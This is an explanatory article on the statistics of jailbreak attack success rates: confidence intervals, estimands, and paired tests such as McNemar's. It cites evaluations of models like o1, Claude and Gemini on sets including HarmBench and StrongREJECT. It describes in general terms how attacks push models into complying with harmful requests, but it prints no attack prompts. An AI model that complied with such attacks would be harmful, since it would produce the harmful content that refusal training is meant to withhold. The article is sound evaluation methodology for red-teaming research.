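# Statistical uncertainty in differences between language models' attack success rates

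## What an attack success rate estimates

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for a phishing email. An attack, or jailbreak, rewrites the request or adds text around it to make the model comply. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests in a test set on which a given attack succeeds against a given model. Researchers use it to compare attacks and to compare models, and they usually describe the model with the lower rate as "more robust". Most test sets contain a few hundred requests or fewer. With so few requests, two equally resistant models will often have different rates, so readers need to know how large a difference chance alone can produce.

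### From a list of requests to a percentage

Every ASR starts from a behavior set: a list of harmful requests, each of which counts as one behavior. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, the paper behind a commonly used set of that name, lay out the rest of the procedure in three steps. The attack turns each behavior into one or more prompts. The model under test answers each prompt. A judge (a person, a simple program or another language model) then decides whether each answer counts as a success for the attacker. With one prompt and one answer per behavior, the rate is the average of the verdicts:

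ASR = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n

Here n is the number of behaviors, and Jᵢ is 1 if the judge finds a success on behavior i and 0 if not. An attack that succeeds on 31 of 100 behaviors has an ASR of 31%. The definition has hardly changed since. For example, *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defenses, uses the same ratio over conversations rather than behaviors.

The name "attack success rate" is slightly misleading. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rate counts goals reached, and that an attack may try hundreds of prompts to reach one goal. A rate that counts a goal as reached if any of many attempts succeeds therefore measures something different from the one-attempt rate defined above.

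Judges also apply different standards. Mazeika and colleagues count a clear attempt at the behavior as a success, even if the code the model writes does not run. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) assesses whether the answer would help an attacker. Its judge scores a refusal 0 and any other answer from 0 to 1, by averaging ratings of how specific and how convincing it is. The result is a mean score, and reporting a share of successes instead requires choosing a cut-off.

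### Four places where chance enters

Anyone who repeats the whole measurement from scratch will probably get a different percentage, for up to four reasons.

- Somebody chose these behaviors out of many possible ones. A teacher who can ask only 20 questions about a year's course gives some students a lucky paper and others an unlucky one.
- Many attacks search for a working prompt by partly random steps, so two attack runs on the same behavior can end with different prompts. Two people who look for the same lost keys, starting in different rooms, will not find them at the same moment, and one may give up first.
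- A chatbot normally picks each next word by a weighted lottery, so the same prompt can draw a refusal once and compliance the next time. A basketball player of constant skill makes one free throw and misses another.
- The judge can get a verdict wrong. Two examiners read the same essay and only one passes it. When Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, had three experts label 200 attack prompts and responses, the experts agreed about 95% of the time.

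An evaluator can remove some of these sources of randomness. Mazeika and colleagues have the model always choose its most probable next word (greedy decoding), which removes random variation in the response and makes the result repeatable. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, object that real chatbots sample their answers, and that a model that looks safe under greedy decoding may still produce harmful text fairly often in use.

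### Standard errors, intervals and p-values

Suppose an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 behaviors. The measured rate is 50%, but another 150 behaviors of the same kind would have given a somewhat different figure. The standard error is the typical size of that variation from one repetition to the next. For a share p of n independent yes-or-no outcomes it is

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

which here gives √(0.5 × 0.5 / 150) = 0.041, or 4.1 percentage points. Because n sits under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many behaviors.

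A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If an evaluator repeated a study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. This does not mean that any particular interval has a 95% probability of containing it. For the 75 successes out of 150, Beyer and colleagues give an interval from 41.7% to 58.3%. That is close to the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, a rule of thumb that fails on very small sets and for rates near 0% or 100%.

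To compare two models, researchers often report a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the two true rates were equal. Beyer and colleagues discuss an OpenAI paper that compared OpenAI's o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the 313 requests of StrongREJECT. From a published chart, they estimate that o1 responded safely to 274 requests and Claude to 247. The failure rates are therefore 12.5% and 21.1%, a gap of 8.6 points. The standard error of the gap is about 3 points, so the gap is about 2.9 standard errors and the p-value is about 0.004.

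A researcher calls a difference "statistically significant" if its p-value is below the significance level, a threshold fixed beforehand and usually set at 0.05. The StrongREJECT gap is significant at that level. The OpenAI paper also claimed that o1 wrongly refuses fewer harmless requests, but the public data support that claim less strongly, with 232 correct answers against 222 on 250 requests and a p-value of about 0.12. This does not show that the two models are equal, because a test on so few requests could easily miss a true difference of 4 points. A p-value of 0.004 is not the probability that the models are equally robust, because it is calculated on the assumption that they are. The calculation also treats the judge's verdicts as correct.

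### The quantity behind the number

These terms all assume that there is a true value from which the measured rate can differ. Statisticians call the true value the estimand and the measured rate the estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues explain the difference with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, compared with 40% on the old one. Nobody disputes that these percentages describe the patients in the trial. But a doctor who concludes that the new treatment is better is making a claim about future patients, and the percentages are only evidence about them.

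Chouldechova and colleagues specify the estimand of an ASR by three things: what counts as a success, which distribution the harmful requests come from, and under what conditions the attack operates. Two ASRs are worth comparing only if these match closely enough for a comparison of the true values to make sense. Otherwise, comparing them is like comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another, and more data will not fix the mismatch.

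Differences in setup can change an ASR substantially. Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens (roughly, words) a model may generate before its answer is judged can change an ASR by up to 30%. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests many times gave an apparent success rate of 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases, and 50% when a language model graded the answers. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that an attack's settings matter so much that one configuration cannot represent the attack. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack against Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in several defensible setups and got rates from 71% to 85%. Each rate was based on 100 behaviors, so some of that spread may be noise.

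The four sources of chance do not include changes in definition or settings. A standard error describes how far an estimate tends to fall from its own estimand, so it cannot show whether two studies had the same estimand.

### These behaviors, or behaviors like these

Even with the success criterion and the conditions fixed, an ASR on 100 behaviors can support a claim about exactly those 100 or about harmful requests in general, and the size of the error bars depends on which claim is meant. *New Report*, the announcement by the US standards institute NIST of the statistical guide *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), uses the corresponding terms "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy".

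Each behavior i has a success probability pᵢ, the chance that one attempt on it succeeds. If the claim concerns only the n listed behaviors, the estimand is the plain average of their pᵢ. A repetition would use the same list, so only the attack run, the sampled response and the judge can vary, and the squared standard error is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), divided by n. If the claim concerns the wider population of behaviors, a repetition would also draw new behaviors. This adds the variance of the pᵢ across behaviors, divided by n, to the squared standard error. The total is the usual p(1 − p)/n, where p is the population mean of the pᵢ.

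If an attack succeeds 10% of the time on half of 100 behaviors and 90% of the time on the other half, the expected ASR is 50%, both for that fixed list and for the wider population of behaviors. The standard error is √(0.09/100), or 3 points, for the fixed list and √(0.25/100), or 5 points, for the wider population. If the attack, model and judge are all deterministic, the attack either always succeeds or always fails on each behavior. With an ASR of 50%, the standard error for the wider population is still 5 points, but for the fixed list it drops to zero because a rerun reproduces the same figure.

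Two models can differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on the population it samples. NIST reports a real example from science questions, and the same arithmetic applies to attacks. NIST also finds that the usual formula, the standard deviation of the results divided by √n, gives valid intervals for the population but unnecessarily wide ones for the benchmark itself.

Researchers who call a model "more robust" are usually making a claim about prompts beyond those they tested, even where the uncertainty they report, if any, applies only to the tested prompts. Beyer and colleagues use the word for a model from which it is harder to elicit undesired behavior, and note that the field has no agreed measure of "harder". In practice, researchers rank models by how often a collection of existing attacks breaks them. Beyer and colleagues' own statistical analysis aims to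 estimate the chance of success on new prompts from the same distribution. Mazeika and colleagues conclude from their tests that robustness does not depend on model size, which would make little sense as a claim about only 400 particular sentences. Chao and colleagues call their 100 behaviors "representative".

There is still a decent case for the narrow reading. A developer who checks whether an update has made a model worse on a fixed list wants to know about that list. These sets also weren't drawn at random. Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4 summarize the usage policies of four companies, wrote behaviors by hand with the summary as a guide, and then removed or altered those with plausible innocent uses. Souly and colleagues kept only requests that current models from major providers refused. The population behind such a set is something like "requests these people would have written under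 the same rules", and calculating a standard error for it requires imagining that the set was drawn from it at random.

That argument is a stronger reason to avoid overconfidence in the wide interval than to prefer the narrow one. Attackers do not restrict themselves to published lists, and a model can do well on a public list because its developer trained on similar requests. An unqualified claim that one model is more robust should carry at least the wider standard error. Even that can be too small, because selecting requests by hand may bias the rate in one direction, and a formula that assumes random draws does not account for that bias. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, on which different models "failed" between 31% and 52% of the time with no attack. Of the ten requests under political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's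 policy, seven borderline and two plainly acceptable. Adding a thousand similar requests would make the estimate more precise, but it would still measure the wrong quantity.

### How many behaviors studies use

The table gives the sizes of four common behavior sets and of the smaller selections that Beyer and colleagues found in published work. The values in the last column come from the wider-population formula at an ASR of 50%, where the standard error is largest, and assume that behaviors are independent.

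| Set or subset | Behaviors | Standard error at 50% ASR (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | 2.2 |
| HarmBench, text only | 400 | 2.5 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 2.8 |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 5.0 |
| Subset, one paper | 159 | 4.0 |
| Subset, two papers | 100 | 5.0 |
| Subset, two papers | 50 | 7.1 |
| Subset, one paper | 40 | 7.9 |

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced AdvBench, describes 500 harmful behaviors, while Souly and colleagues and Beyer and colleagues both count 520. HarmBench has 510 behaviors, of which 110 involve images. Another 100 ask for copyrighted text and have a separate judge, so a text result on HarmBench may cover 400 behaviors, or 300 if it excludes the copyright ones. Chao and colleagues took 18% of JailbreakBench from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition, so agreement between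 overlapping benchmarks is weaker confirmation than it looks.

Papers use subsets mostly because some attacks need hundreds of thousands of model evaluations per behavior. Beyer and colleagues use them too. The subset of 40 comes from an earlier paper that four of them wrote with another researcher, and their own experiments on attack settings use the first 100 behaviors of HarmBench. They concede that a small set is enough when the effect is large, and they object more to selections that authors document poorly or not at all. If a paper does not list the 50 behaviors it used, nobody else can test another model on them, and without the selection rule it is hard to tell what wider population they represent.

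## Confidence intervals for one model's rate on a small set

The two-standard-error rule of thumb fails when the attack success rate is near 0%, as it often is for well-defended models. Better formulas take hardly any more effort.

The four intervals below all assume that the evaluator draws n behaviors independently from the wider population and that each gets one verdict, with the same chance p of a success. The number of successes x then follows a binomial distribution, and the measured rate is p̂ = x/n. Behaviors that share a harm category or an attack template violate the independence assumption, which usually makes all four intervals too narrow.

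### The normal approximation (Wald)

The textbook interval, which statisticians call the Wald interval, is

p̂ ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 10 successes in 100 the standard error is 3 points, and the interval runs from 4.1% to 15.9%.

The formula makes two approximations. It assumes that p̂ varies around p in a bell curve, which the central limit theorem guarantees only as n grows large. It also uses the measured rate in the standard error, because the true rate is unknown. This substitution is a serious problem at low rates, since a sample that happens to have too few successes gives both an estimate that is too low and a standard error that is too small. With 0 successes in 100, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though 100 failures don't prove that the attack can never work. With one, two or three successes in 100, the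 lower limit is negative.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that the Wald interval's coverage, meaning how often it contains the true rate, is erratic. With 100 trials, a nominal 95% interval has 95.2% coverage if the true rate is 10.6%, but only 91.1% if it is 10.7%. Coverage drops abruptly because successes come in whole numbers. Every sample with six successes gives the same interval, which ends at 10.65% and so contains a true rate of 10.6% but not 10.7%.

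More data can make the coverage worse. At a true rate of 0.5%, coverage climbs to 94.5% at 591 trials and drops to 79.2% at 592, where the upper end of the interval for a single success falls just below 0.5%. Many textbooks allow the Wald interval if the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least 5. Brown and colleagues show that under this rule the coverage can fall to 87.5% or lower, even on very large samples.

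### The Wilson interval

Edwin Wilson's interval of 1927 keeps the bell curve but drops the substitution. It consists of every candidate value p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, with the standard error calculated from the candidate itself:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z √( p(1 − p) / n )

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in p, and its two solutions are the limits:

( x + z²/2 ± z √( n p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4 ) ) / ( n + z² )

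For 10 successes in 100, the interval is (11.92 ± 6.19) / 103.84, or 5.5% to 17.4%. It extends further above the estimate than below it because higher candidate rates have larger standard errors, and so remain compatible with the data at a greater distance from the estimate. For 0 successes in 100, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is z²/(n + z²) = 3.84/103.84, or 3.7%.

Wilson's interval contains the true rate too rarely when that rate is very close to zero. Brown and colleagues found that on large samples its coverage drops to 83.8% when the true rate is about 0.18/n, which is 0.18% for 100 behaviors. At that rate, a single success puts the lower limit above the true rate. This error makes the model look more vulnerable than it is, so it cannot support a false claim of robustness. Brown and colleagues suggest reducing the lower limit for one success to 0.051/n, which removes the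 worst of the drop in coverage.

The Agresti–Coull interval is a close substitute for the Wilson interval when calculating by hand. It adds two successes and two failures to the data and then applies the Wald formula. Brown and colleagues recommend it for samples above 40 because it is simple and differs little from the Wilson interval at those sizes.

### The Clopper-Pearson interval

Clopper and Pearson's 1934 method uses the binomial distribution directly instead of approximating it with a bell curve. For x observed successes, the lower limit is the true success rate p at which x or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer would. Software finds both limits numerically. For 10 successes in 100, they are 4.9% and 17.6%. For 0 in 100, the upper limit solves (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.025, which gives 3.6%. Beyer and colleagues give an interval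 of 41.7% to 58.3% for 75 successes in 150, which is also a Clopper-Pearson interval (Wilson's would be 42.1% to 57.9%).

If the binomial model holds, the exact interval's coverage never falls below 95%, whatever the true rate and however small the set, but the interval is wider on average than Wilson's. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, shows that the average difference is about 1/n, or 1 percentage point on 100 behaviors and a quarter of a point on 400. The difference barely depends on the true rate or the confidence level.

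Statisticians disagree about whether the exact interval's extra width is justified. Brown and colleagues call the interval "wastefully conservative". Thulin points out that some regulators require exact intervals and that the binomial model often describes the data accurately, which is unusual for a statistical model. His formula for the interval's expected width also helps in choosing a sample size. At a true rate of 5%, an expected width of 5 percentage points requires about 330 behaviors, more than StrongREJECT contains.

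### The Bayesian interval

A Bayesian analysis describes the true rate by a probability distribution, called the prior before the data come in and the posterior afterwards. If every rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible beforehand (a uniform prior), the posterior after x successes in n is

Beta( x + 1, n − x + 1 )

The Beta distributions are a standard family of curves over the range from 0 to 1. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the curve. For 10 successes in 100, the interval is 5.6% to 17.5%. Given the prior, this interval has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, unlike a confidence interval.

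The prior is the weak point, because under a uniform prior an ASR of 90% is as plausible as one of 1%, which few people would believe about a well-defended model. The choice of prior has little effect with ten successes, but it matters with none. For 0 successes in 100 attempts, the uniform prior gives an interval of 0.03% to 3.6%. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that puts more weight near 0% and 100%, lowers the upper limit to 2.5%. Brown and colleagues consider that limit too low and replace it with the Clopper-Pearson one. They also set the lower limit to zero when there are no successes, because the percentile rule would otherwise exclude the possibility that the attack never works.

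Beyer and colleagues write that a uniform prior leads to the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is only approximately true. Clopper-Pearson takes its lower limit from Beta(x, n − x + 1) and its upper limit from Beta(x + 1, n − x), so it is slightly wider than the interval from a uniform prior.

### How often each interval contains the true rate

Each method's coverage at a given true rate is the sum of the binomial probabilities of all counts x whose interval contains that rate, so no simulation is needed. The results below are for 100 behaviors and nominal 95% intervals.

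| True rate | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 92% | 98% | 92% |
| 5% | 88% | 97% | 98% | 97% |
| 50% | 94% | 94% | 96% | 94% |

At a true rate of 1%, about 37% of test sets of this size contain no successes, and each of those gives a Wald interval of 0% to 0%. At a true rate of 5%, 12% of Wald intervals miss the true rate, and nearly all of those lie entirely below it, so the typical error makes the model look safer than it is.

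### What "no successful attacks" rules out

Suppose an attack fails on all n behaviors. If the true rate is p, the probability of that outcome is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest true rate that remains plausible at the 95% level is the one at which this probability equals 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three".

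- On 50 behaviors, zero successes rule out true rates above about 6% (5.8% by the exact equation).
- On 100 behaviors, the size of JailbreakBench, they rule out rates above about 3%.
- On 400 behaviors, the size of HarmBench's text set, they rule out rates above about 0.75%.

The limit for 100 behaviors is lower than the 3.6% and 3.7% above because the rule is one-sided. It applies the whole 5% error probability to the upper limit, whereas a two-sided interval applies half of it to the lower limit. The one-sided version suits a claim that the rate is below some value. A single success raises the limit for 100 behaviors from 3% to about 4.7%.

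By the same rule, an evaluator needs about 300 behaviors without a success to exclude a rate of 1%, and about 3,000 to exclude 0.1%. A rate of 0.75% is not negligible for a widely used model, since 100,000 harmful requests of the same kind would lead to about 750 successes. The bound applies only to the attack the evaluator ran, under the settings of the test.

### The simulation by Bowyer and colleagues

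Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT stands for central limit theorem), tested these methods in simulations meant to resemble language model evaluations. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Each question was an independent yes-or-no outcome with that success rate. They computed intervals at nominal levels from 80% to 99.5% and counted how many contained the true rate. Five repetitions with different random seeds changed the measured coverage by only about 0.1 percentage points.

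With 100 questions, the nominal 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller sets. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals had coverage close to the nominal level at every set size. For any coverage the Wald intervals actually reached, another method reached the same coverage with a shorter interval.

The simulation favors the Bayesian method because the true rates were drawn from the method's own uniform prior, so Bowyer and colleagues repeated it with true rates from other distributions, including one centered on about 17%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide on very small sets, but this problem quickly diminished as the number of questions grew.

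The 92.5% coverage is an average over all true rates, and only a tenth of the simulated rates were below 10%. Well-defended models mostly have true rates in that range, where coverage is much worse than the average.

### Why the plain bootstrap fails too

The bootstrap is a popular way to get a confidence interval without a formula. The analyst draws n verdicts at random, with replacement, from the n observed ones and computes their success rate. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these rates is the interval. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 resamples per dataset and still found coverage well below the nominal level on small sets.

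For yes-or-no data, the bootstrap has the same flaw as the Wald interval. Each resample is equivalent to n coin tosses with success probability p̂, so the method treats the measured rate as if it were the true one. If all 100 verdicts are failures, every resample contains 100 failures and the interval has zero width. With one success in 100, the bootstrap gives 0% to 3%, compared with 0.2% to 5.4% from Wilson's formula. More resamples cannot help, because they add no information about behaviors that the evaluator never tested.

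Bowyer and colleagues found both failures in real evaluations, on a tool-use test with 20 questions and a mathematics test with 15. Some Wald intervals had zero width, and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

### Does the choice matter at a few hundred behaviors?

Many ASRs come from several hundred behaviors, and at that size the choice of interval usually matters little for rates in the middle of the range. For 80 successes in 400, Wald gives 16.1% to 23.9% and Wilson gives 16.4% to 24.2%. A shift of 0.3 points will not change anyone's conclusion, and clustering or judge errors can easily matter more. Bowyer and colleagues don't dispute that the normal approximation is usually sufficient when its assumptions hold, but they argue that nobody can say in advance which n is large enough and that the alternatives are just as easy to use. One function in SciPy, a standard Python library,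 returns both the Wilson and the Clopper-Pearson limits.

Some evidence against Wald intervals at these sizes is weaker than it sounds. *Poor performance of Wald CIs for proportions* (Goldstein-Greenwood, 2025) reports simulations with samples of 25 to 550 and true rates from 5% to 95%. Coverage was below 95% in 79% of the settings for Wald and 46% for Wilson. These figures ignore the size of the shortfall, so coverage of 94.8% counts the same as coverage of 85%. With 2,500 simulations per setting, even a method with exactly 95% coverage would land slightly below 95% about half the time. The comparison does show that Wald coverage, unlike Wilson coverage, is systematically too low.

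The Wald interval can be unreliable at low rates even on a set of several hundred behaviors, because its coverage depends more on the number of successes than on the number of behaviors. At a true rate of 1%, a set of 400 behaviors yields four successes on average, and the 95% Wald interval contains the true rate only about 91% of the time. At a true rate of 0.5%, coverage on the same set falls to about 86%. The better a model resists attack, the larger the set must be before the normal approximation becomes acceptable.

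Wilson's interval is therefore a sensible default for a single ASR. Clopper-Pearson is better when a safety decision depends on an upper limit and an interval that is too narrow would have serious consequences. The table gives 95% Wilson intervals, in percent, for four measured rates.

| Measured ASR | 50 behaviors | 100 behaviors | 200 behaviors | 400 behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 to 7.1 | 0 to 3.7 | 0 to 1.9 | 0 to 1.0 |
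| 5% | 1.6 to 14.9 | 2.2 to 11.2 | 2.7 to 9.0 | 3.3 to 7.6 |
| 20% | 11.2 to 33.0 | 13.3 to 28.9 | 15.0 to 26.1 | 16.4 to 24.2 |
| 50% | 36.6 to 63.4 | 40.4 to 59.6 | 43.1 to 56.9 | 45.1 to 54.9 |

A rate of exactly 5% is impossible on 50 behaviors because it would require 2.5 successes, so the interval in that entry lies between those for two successes (1.1% to 13.5%) and three (2.1% to 16.2%). Even with 400 behaviors, the upper limit at a measured rate of 5% is more than twice the lower limit.

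Published rates for well-defended models often fall in the top two rows or between them. *Automating Deception* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2025) reports an ASR of 0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku on 500 requests for offensive content. The Wilson intervals are 0% to 0.8% and 0.4% to 2.3%. Two models can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, as these do, so judging the gap requires an interval for the difference.

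## Testing the difference between two models on the same behaviors

Suppose an attack succeeds against model A on 30 of 200 behaviors (15%) and against model B on 44 of the same 200 (22%). Many papers would call A more robust on that basis. Whether chance could explain the 7-point gap depends partly on the number of behaviors for which the attack succeeds against both models, which cannot be calculated from the two rates.

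### Overlapping intervals and the two-proportion test

The 95% Wilson intervals are 10.7% to 20.6% for A and 16.8% to 28.2% for B. Readers often take such an overlap as proof that a gap is not significant, but that rule is too strict. Two intervals separate only when the gap exceeds the sum of their half-widths. The chance errors in two independent rates rarely both reach their full size in opposite directions, so the standard error of the gap is smaller than the sum of the two standard errors. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

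standard error of the gap = √( SE_A² + SE_B² )

If both rates have the same standard error s, their 95% confidence intervals stop overlapping at a gap of 3.92s, but a gap of 1.96 × √2 × s = 2.77s is already significant at the 5% level. Requiring separate intervals therefore amounts to using a significance level of about 0.6%. If B had 48 successes instead of 44, its interval would start at 18.6% and still overlap with A's, but the p-value would be 0.023. Intervals that don't overlap do, in practice, imply a significant gap.

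The usual test for two independent rates is the two-proportion test. It assumes for the sake of argument that the models have the same true rate, estimates that rate from the pooled data (p̄ = 74/400 = 18.5%), and divides the gap by the resulting standard error:

z = ( p̂_B − p̂_A ) / √( 2 p̄(1 − p̄) / n )

Here z is 0.07/0.0388 = 1.80, and the p-value is about 0.07. A 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.6 to 14.6 points. Fisher's exact test, which doesn't rely on the normal approximation, gives a p-value of about 0.09.

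The choice between these tests matters more when successes are rare. Attacks succeeded on 0 of 500 requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5 of 500 for Claude 3 Haiku. The two-proportion test gives p = 0.025 for this difference, while Fisher's test gives p = 0.06. Five successes are too few to conclude firmly whether the models differ.

### The paired variance

The two-proportion test suits models that received different behaviors. Most comparisons use the same behaviors for both models, and some requests are easier to get past any model than others. If a behavior set happens to contain many easy requests, both rates go up and the gap between them changes much less. A paired comparison takes account of this by looking at the difference on each behavior, which is 1 if the attack succeeds only against B, −1 if it succeeds only against A, and 0 if the two outcomes agree. The average of these differences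 is the gap, and its variance is

Var(gap) = ( Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B) ) / n

Var(A) and Var(B) are p_A(1 − p_A) and p_B(1 − p_B). The covariance, Cov(A, B), measures how much the two models' outcomes vary together. For yes-or-no outcomes, it is the share of behaviors on which the attack succeeds against both models, minus the share expected if the outcomes were unrelated (p_A × p_B). If they are unrelated, the covariance is zero and pairing does not make the estimated difference more precise.

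Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, recommends paired analysis whenever two language models answer the same questions. He expects scores to be positively correlated even across unrelated models, which makes the smaller standard error a "free" gain. In his example, an imaginary model called Galleon beats another, Dreadnought, by 2.5 points on one test and loses by 3.1 and 2.7 points on two others. Only the win is significant, because its paired standard error is 0.7 points, compared with 2.1 and 1.7 points for the losses. The 2,500 questions behind the 2.7-point loss are 250 questions translated into several languages, and Miller's standard error allows for that clustering. If the 2,500 questions were independent, that loss would also be significant.

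The gain from pairing is less certain for attacks than for exam questions. Many attacks search for a separate prompt for each model, and a prompt may exploit a weakness that only one model has. Bowyer and colleagues note that a negative correlation between the two models' results makes the variance of a paired difference larger than the unpaired formula gives. A paired analysis is still correct then, but an unpaired one would understate the uncertainty.

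### McNemar's test

The same totals of 30 and 44 can come from very different patterns of outcomes. The table shows two of them.

| | Much overlap | Little overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds against both models | 26 | 8 |
| Against A only | 4 | 22 |
| Against B only | 18 | 36 |
| Against neither | 152 | 134 |
| Correlation of outcomes | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Standard error of the gap (points) | 2.3 | 3.8 |
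| Exact McNemar p-value | 0.004 | 0.09 |
| 95% Tango interval for the gap (points) | 2.6 to 12.1 | −0.5 to 14.5 |

McNemar's test uses only the discordant behaviors, those on which the attack succeeds against one model and fails against the other. If the two models have the same true rate, a discordant behavior is equally likely to go either way, like a fair coin toss. In the first pattern there are 22 tosses, and only 4 went against A. The probability of 4 or fewer heads in 22 tosses is

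( 1 + 22 + 231 + 1,540 + 7,315 ) / 2²² = 0.0022

The numbers in the bracket count the ways to get 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 heads, respectively. Doubling the result, to allow for an equally lopsided outcome in the other direction, gives the exact two-sided p-value of 0.004. In the second pattern, the attack succeeded only against A on 22 of the 58 discordant behaviors. A fair coin would produce a split this lopsided much more often.

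The 152 behaviors on which the attack failed against both models do not enter the calculation. For the same reason, *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, an audit of video question-answering systems, treats the number of discordant items as the effective sample size of a paired comparison.

The exact test's drawback is that it is conservative. Tosses come in whole numbers, so its error rate is usually below 5% instead of exactly 5%. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the error rates of several versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact version gave false positives in at most 3.7% of cases. They prefer the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value. Its error rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios, though this isn't guaranteed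 in others. The exact version also needed more data, with an average of 113 pairs to detect a 15-point difference with 80% power, compared with 104 for mid-p.

For the two patterns above, the mid-p values are 0.003 and 0.07. The second is close to the unpaired result, as expected when the outcomes are almost uncorrelated, so the exact test's 0.09 is higher mostly because that test is conservative. Evaluators can defend either version if they choose it before seeing the results. Fagerland and colleagues advise against reporting the exact test at all, which seems too strong where a false claim of robustness would be harmful.

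### An interval for the paired difference

A p-value does not tell a developer how much more robust a model might be. The simplest interval for a paired gap uses the standard error

√( ( d − gap² ) / n )

where d is the share of behaviors that are discordant. For the first pattern, d is 22/200 = 0.11, the standard error is 2.3 points, and the interval is 7 ± 4.5, or 2.5 to 11.5 points. This is the Wald method again, and it has the same weakness when there is little to count. If the attack had produced identical outcomes on all 200 behaviors, the interval would have zero width.

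Tango's interval, from 1998, corrects this in the way that Wilson's does for a single rate. It keeps every candidate gap θ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with the standard error calculated from the candidate. With a behaviors for A only and b for B only, the condition is

| b − a − nθ | ≤ 1.96 √( n ( 2q + θ(1 − θ) ) )

Here q is the most likely probability of an "A only" outcome if the true gap is θ. *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives the solution, which in this notation is

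q = ( √( k² + 8naθ(1 − θ) ) − k ) / 4n, with k = (2n + a − b)θ − a − b

A short program can try values of θ until it finds the two limits. If the two models have identical outcomes on 200 behaviors, the interval runs from −1.9 to 1.9 points instead of having zero width. At θ = 0 the condition reduces to the large-sample form of McNemar's test, so the interval excludes zero exactly when that test is significant. Newcombe's method instead combines the Wilson limits of the two models and corrects for the correlation between their outcomes.

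### Published totals cannot decide the matter

If an attack succeeds on 30 behaviors against one model and 44 against the other, the number on which it succeeds against both can be anything from 0 to 30. The exact p-value is 0.13 if that number is 0 and 0.0001 if it is 30, so a reader who has only the two rates can't tell whether the difference is significant.

The totals alone are sometimes enough to show that a difference is significant. On the 313 StrongREJECT requests, o1 failed on about 39 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on about 66. Even if the two models never failed on the same request, which is the least favorable case, the exact paired p-value is about 0.01, so the gap is significant whatever the overlap. On the 250 harmless requests, with 18 and 28 wrong refusals, the p-value could be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.18 depending on the overlap, so the totals are not enough to tell whether the difference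 is significant.

In real data, too, the larger of two gaps can be the less significant one. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of guardrails, tested 100 prompts per condition in two variants and applied the exact McNemar test. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, one attack's success rate fell from 52% to 28%, with a p-value of 0.000003. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it fell from 42% to 17%, a larger drop but with a higher p-value of 0.00001. A two-proportion test would give Gemini's drop the lower p-value.

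Because that study published its p-values, a reader can work out the counts behind them. With totals of 52 and 28, only one split of the discordant prompts, 26 against 2, gives a p-value of 0.000003. For Gemini the split is 29 against 4. *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data* (Hirji and Fagerland, 2011) developed this kind of reconstruction for medical studies, which often present paired results as if they were unpaired. The method works only if a study used a paired test and reported the p-value precisely enough.

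Without any such information, outside readers have to use the weaker, unpaired test. In *evalci*, a paper describing a statistics library, Chandrahas (2026) re-examined nine models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. The individual answers were not public, so Chandrahas could run only unpaired tests. Three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant after a correction for testing many pairs, though a paired analysis might have found fewer such gaps.

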